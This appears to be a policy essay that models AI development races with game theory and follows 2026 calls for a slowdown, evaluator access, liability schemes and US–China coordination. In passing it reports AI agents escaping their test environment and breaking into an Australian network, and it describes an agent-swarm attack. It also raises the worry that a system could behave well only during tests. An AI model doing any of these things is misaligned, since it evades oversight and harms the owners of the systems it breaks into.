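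The same can happen with training methods. Suppose two developers use a proven method with a flaw that has a 5% chance of making both systems fail together, which would cost each developer 100. A second method fails more often, 8% of the time, but independently of the first, and would reduce its user's profits by 6. If one developer switched, the chance of a joint failure would fall from 5% to 0.4%, saving each developer an expected 4.6. The pair would gain 9.2 at a cost of 6, even though the second method is less reliable. But the developer that switched would give up 6 to save 4.6, so neither switches.

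### Who pays to remove a common flaw

Knowing how to fix a shared flaw is a public good. Suppose a flaw shared by five developers has a 2% chance of ruining them all, each has $100 billion to lose, and finding a fix would cost $5 billion. The fix is worth $2 billion to each developer and $10 billion to the five together, so no developer would pay for it alone, although all would gain by splitting the cost. If the disaster would also do $10 trillion of harm to other people, the fix is worth another $200 billion to them, but that benefit doesn't affect the developers' own profits or losses.

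If the research cost only $1 billion, any one of the five would gain by paying for all of it. But each would prefer that another paid, and they might lose time waiting for one another.

Developers have private reasons to fund some safety research. Dung and Mai point out that training on human feedback is commercially valuable because it makes systems more helpful as well as safer. Companies will therefore tend to fund techniques that improve their products, but these techniques also have the most weaknesses in common. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will fund Scientist AI or iterated amplification, which avoid most of those weaknesses but could leave a company behind its rivals. They suggest that publicly funded projects would be better placed to develop these two approaches.

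Sharing a fix is easier than paying to develop one. A developer that already has a fix can give it away at little cost, and doing so helps protect it from its rivals' failures. It has less incentive to share if the fix would also make its rivals' systems more capable. It may also have to admit that its own systems had the flaw, which could bring lawsuits and drive customers to rivals that have not yet found the same flaw in their own systems.

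## What each answer means for coordination

"Coordination" can mean anything from publishing accident reports to signing a treaty with inspectors and penalties. How much of it the world needs depends on whether losing control of AI is a collective-action problem or a single-actor problem.

| What is wrong | What would help | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misjudge the danger | Shared test results and incident reports | Anyone with evidence |
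| A developer endangers outsiders, with no race | Liability or regulation | Its own government |
| Stag hunt | Assurance and verification | Every developer able to deploy |
| Prisoner's dilemma, or a race to deploy first | Enforced limits or changed payoffs | Every racer, and someone who can punish cheating |
| The least careful developer sets the risk | Bringing in the laggards | The least careful developers |
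| Everyone's systems share a flaw | Joint safety research | Whoever can pay for it or do it |
| Many small deployments add up | A tax or limit on all of them | Governments |

### Matching the remedy to the problem

If developers misjudge the danger, good evidence may be enough to change what they do. But disclosure can bring lawsuits, so a developer that finds problems in its own systems has reason to keep quiet. Requiring all developers to report incidents should therefore work better than asking them to. The requirement would be a small burden, because nobody would have to slow down unless the evidence convinced them to.

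In a stag hunt, developers also need evidence about one another. Suppose the chance of ruin is 50%, so that in Grace's race a developer must be 80% sure that its rival is holding back before it does the same. At first it thinks the rival is as likely to race as to hold back. Then the rival is visited by an inspector who clears every developer that is holding back, but also clears one in ten that are racing. If the inspector clears the rival, the developer can be 91% sure that the rival is holding back, which is enough.

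In a prisoner's dilemma, the same report would change nothing. In the RAND model with a shared cost of 15, a country gets 60 if neither side accelerates and 69 if it accelerates alone, so it gains 9 by cheating even when it is certain its rival won't. Inspection helps only if a penalty follows. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, a penalty above 10 turns the game into a stag hunt, and a penalty above about 27 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.

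With a weakest-link risk, an agreement's value depends mostly on who joins. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of deploying a dangerous system and a fifth has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of them does so is 23%. If the four careful developers halve their risk, the overall chance falls only to 22%, but if the careless one halves its risk, the overall chance falls to 14%. An agreement among the most safety-minded companies may therefore be the least useful kind, though it may also be the easiest to reach. If everyone's systems share a flaw, developers need to research it jointly, because each may be unwilling to pay for a public good alone.

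### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues compare expected payoffs to derive five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate when it is unsure whether others will. Let p be the chance that its rival holds back. In the payoff letters used for the three games, the company does better by holding back if pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P. The last column applies the factors to Tan's race with a prize of 100, in which a developer must be 37% sure that its rival will hold back, and shows how sure it must be when one payoff changes by 20.

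| Factor | What it means | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival is more likely to hold back | still 37%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more (higher R) | 30% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less (higher S) | 19% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone brings less (lower T) | 30% |
| Shared downside | A mutual race is worse (lower P) | 19% |

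One policy can change several factors. A fine of 20 on any developer that rushes lowers both T and P, which reduces the trust needed to 14%. The comparison uses the payoffs a company believes it faces, so showing the company that a mutual race is already dangerous has the same effect as making the race more dangerous, which nobody should want to do.

Askell and colleagues note that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, and Tan's numbers show why. If the prize is 250 instead of 100, a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still gains 50 by rushing. More trust and lower exposure can't remove that gain. Mutual restraint becomes stable only if the increase in R (the payoff when both hold back) and the decrease in T (the payoff for rushing while the rival holds back) add up to more than 50.

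Trust also tends to encourage more trust, because a company that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival a reason to do the same. Suspicion spreads in the same way. Vague agreements are dangerous because companies cannot tell whether a rival has broken one. Close competition adds to the danger, which is why OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it.

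Industries sometimes police themselves. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and shares good practice. The institute has the better reputation, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors its work and can impose sanctions.

### Liability and a shared prize

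The developers in Tan's model rush because a disaster would harm each of them just as much whether it leads or follows. With his example numbers, leading is better than following once the prize exceeds about 7, but deployment benefits the two developers as a pair only if the prize exceeds 350. Tan proposes two ways to close this gap.

One option is a liability that falls on the leader alone. Before deploying, a developer would have to place a large sum with an independent custodian or tie it up in a catastrophe bond, whose holders lose their money if a specified event occurs. The follower has no money at stake, so the liability does not cancel out of the comparison. The gap closes when the liability is twice the loss that each side would suffer in a disaster, because the leader is then liable for the harm to both. Harm to bystanders, which Tan's model leaves out, would have to be added to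 that amount.

The other is to give the follower part of the prize, for example through a "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute very large profits from AI. The table applies Tan's formulas to the example in which each side loses 400 in a disaster.

| Liability | Follower's share of the prize | Prize above which leading is better |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 7 |
| 100 | none | 50 |
| 400 | none | 179 |
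| 800 | none | 350 |
| none | 25% | 14 |
| none | 40% | 36 |
| none | 49% | 357 |
| 400 | 25% | 357 |

Even a small liability delays deployment considerably, whereas sharing the prize does little until the follower gets nearly half. But combining half of the full liability with a quarter of the prize achieves as much as either remedy alone at full strength.

Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability is most useful for disasters that people would survive, such as a power grid failure. A leader might also willingly give up its deposit if winning gave it power over everyone else.

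Ordinary liability is also weak because the worst catastrophes may leave no court to order payment and nobody to receive it. Tan would therefore have developers forfeit their deposits for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. His formula is less strict, since developers lose the deposit only if control fails. If an uncertified developer always lost its deposit, a deposit of 240 would deter it as well as 800 does in the table. But a developer with a certificate would then have nothing extra at stake, so the scheme would depend on certifiers who can recognise a dangerous system, including one that behaves well only during tests.

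Promises to share the prize are hard to enforce. Sharing matters most if the winner can dominate everyone else, but such a winner could refuse to share. A company can share profits more easily than a state can share military superiority. Still, a credible promise would help when a laggard learns that its rival is about to deploy, which is when verification is weakest. If the laggard expects a good share of the benefits, it has less reason to rush out an unsafe system.

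### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

If developers' own interests would have kept them careful, a binding agreement would delay useful technology with no benefit. To illustrate what delay can mean, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later. An agreement also gives power to whoever writes and enforces it. Companies could use it to protect their lead, and governments could use inspections for other purposes.

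If people instead rely on self-interest and it fails, the harm may be permanent. Suppose an agreement would cost the world $200 billion in delayed benefits and, if needed, would avert the expected loss of about $4 trillion in the earlier example of a developer that gambles with other people's lives and property. The agreement is worth having if the chance that it is needed is more than 5%. If it also brings a 1% chance of lasting tyranny, and that would be as bad as the $99.9 trillion disaster, its expected cost rises by about $1 trillion and the threshold rises to 30%. People who fear concentrated power can therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence before they accept a global authority than before they accept a duty to report accidents.

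Confusing a stag hunt with a prisoner's dilemma is also harmful. If developers in a prisoner's dilemma rely on promises, some will cheat and the honest ones will fall behind. Developers who mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma may dismiss a pause that would have lasted, and race because they expect everyone else to.

### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of rival AI companies publicly called for slower progress and stated their conditions for accepting it. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents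 could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
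2. **Democratic coordination:** leading companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis agreed publicly the same day. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He wanted progress to be "slower than it otherwise could be", but not to stop. Days earlier, his colleague Chris Lehane had written that OpenAI would work with other leading companies with or without government support. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*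 (2026) also reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that the plan would let a few powerful companies from one country set the limits for everyone. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that companies would control the audits themselves until they made their commitments firm and public. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, thought a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" because it would need so much cooperation between companies and countries. She suggested that governments hold companies accountable for the risks they create and limit their access to electricity and water, which would change companies' incentives without requiring rivals to agree.

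### The White House accord

The Trump administration had long preferred light regulation, partly to stay ahead of China. On 29 September it answered the companies with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). They accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

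The accord brought in Meta, whose chief executive had rejected a coordinated slowdown, so it covers more companies than the September statements did. It is voluntary and has no penalties, so it would do little in a prisoner's dilemma. It could provide some of the assurance that developers need in a stag hunt, if the evaluators are independent and the companies trust their findings. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding, which would bring it closer to the arrangement in the nuclear industry.

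### The antitrust lawsuit

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could count as one. Amodei foresaw this problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, "or at least enable" the talks by giving the companies a waiver.

On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They trace the alleged agreement to July, when senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the government to support a global effort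 to slow automated AI development.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. Their position therefore allows the remedies that suit a single-actor problem, as well as limits that a government enforces. They oppose a private agreement among rivals, which is the simplest remedy for a stag hunt.

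Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the executives' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. If public promises of restraint become evidence in court, executives may make fewer of them, which would make it harder for rivals to learn one another's intentions. Gomez opposes a waiver because he thinks a small group of companies should not write the rules behind it. A law that set the same limits for everyone would address both concerns better than a waiver, because the companies would not need to agree on anything and the rules would be written by legislators, who answer to voters.

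### What had changed by December

OpenAI paused some training for a second time in late September, after more of its agents escaped their test environment. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace of progress.

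Anthropic also set its own rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

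| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic acted alone, and OpenAI promised to follow |
| Pause in training after an escape | OpenAI acted alone |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve the next | Anthropic acted alone |
| 60- to 90-day wait | A law that binds every leading developer |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | Other companies, with government support |
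| Limits that include China | Agreement between states, with verification |

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who had called for a full stop, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that only six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days under Anthropic's own rule would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 90 days under the proposed law would total about 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by that standard the law might provide enough time and Anthropic's rule would not. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because a company can do other useful work while it waits.

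### Which game the companies' conditions fit

In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down "without some assurance that the other would not take advantage of that fact". But if assurance is all they lack, they are in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it were confident the other would too.

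Amodei's conditions depend on the size of the sacrifice. Anthropic takes steps that require little sacrifice on its own, as it would in a harmony game. It will also wait two weeks alone, but wants a law before anyone waits eight to twelve weeks. The request for a law fits both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, as does Hassabis's remark that he would support a pause if every competitor paused.

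Embedded evaluators are more informative, because a company that planned to cheat would not want outsiders in its offices. The evidence would be stronger if the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's permission and the company could not dismiss them.

Amodei also describes how companies can benefit from being careful without any agreement between them. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Competition for staff may well spread practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt. It seems less likely to spread a long delay, which could make a company fall behind its competitors.

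He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Several of the models predict a harmony game when the danger is very high, and in that game a developer should stop. But Anthropic would have to recognise the danger in time, and rivals cannot check in advance that it would keep this promise. For now he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

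### Whether commercial interest explains the calls

A company in the lead gains if everyone slows down, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself. Amodei says an advantage of a coordinated slowdown is that companies would keep their commercial position.

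This explains Amodei's position better than Altman's. By Karpf's account, OpenAI was losing to Anthropic, and a company that is behind has reason to oppose a freeze. But OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the summer's incidents, so it stood to gain if its rivals slowed down too. It also had a damaged reputation to repair.

The stock market evidence is mixed. AI shares fell in the week after the September statements, and Altman said OpenAI would delay its own sale of shares, so talk of a slowdown had a financial cost. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its two-week waiting period. Investors apparently did not expect the wait to hurt the company, and may have thought a reputation for safety would help it.

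The commercial reading and the safety reading can both be true. Companies that agree to slow down may escape a race that harms them all, just as companies that agree on prices escape a price war. For everyone else, the important question is whether the agreement makes AI safer or only more expensive. Two signs would be how the companies use the extra time and whether they support rules that bind them as tightly as they bind smaller competitors, since costly rules can also keep newcomers out of a market.

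The Hugging Face attack is also a partial test of Tan's prediction that a warning shot will not slow a race unless it changes the payoffs. Pauses, inspections and calls for new laws followed, which is more than his model would lead us to expect. But nearly all the voluntary steps required little sacrifice, and those that required more still depended on a government changing the payoffs.

### Whether the United States and China share enough

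A government has more reason than a company to prevent a loss of control, because it is responsible for more of the people who would suffer. In the earlier example, the developer would accept a 10% risk of losing control, while the limit for the whole world was about 1%. Suppose the United States received half of the world's $1 trillion gain and suffered a quarter of the $99.9 trillion loss, which is roughly its share of the world economy. Its limit would be about 2%. A government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore forbid most of the gambles this developer would take, and could do so without a treaty. Fear that a rival state will deploy first weakens this interest.

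The American and Chinese governments have acknowledged some common ground. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, planned its next meeting for November, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's did into an Australian one, the channel could keep China from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack.

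These remedies address ignorance and mistaken belief, and they may be the right place to start. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity by the time of the summit, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. A leader who sees little danger has no reason to slow AI development, and the other side can't count on him to hold back.

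Even if both leaders feared the same disaster, that fear alone would not be enough to make them agree to slow down. They might still be in a prisoner's dilemma, and they would have to agree on terms, which is hard when one side is ahead. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. For China, a slowdown on those terms might mean accepting second place, and in Roussel and colleagues' model of unequal states, the laggard is often the one that keeps racing.

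Amodei therefore ranks possible agreements by difficulty. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. A requirement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a general slowdown or pause hardest of all. This order makes sense because a state that keeps its promise not to help anyone build biological weapons loses little if the other side cheats, whereas a state that pauses alone could lose its whole strategic position.

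He argues that a speed limit would be a smaller sacrifice than people fear, because slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. The comparison is weaker for verification, because satellites could count missile silos but can't show whether the computers in a data centre are training a new model or serving customers. Tan's proposals for verification include monitoring built into the chips, which might show the difference, but each government would have to accept it in its own data centres.
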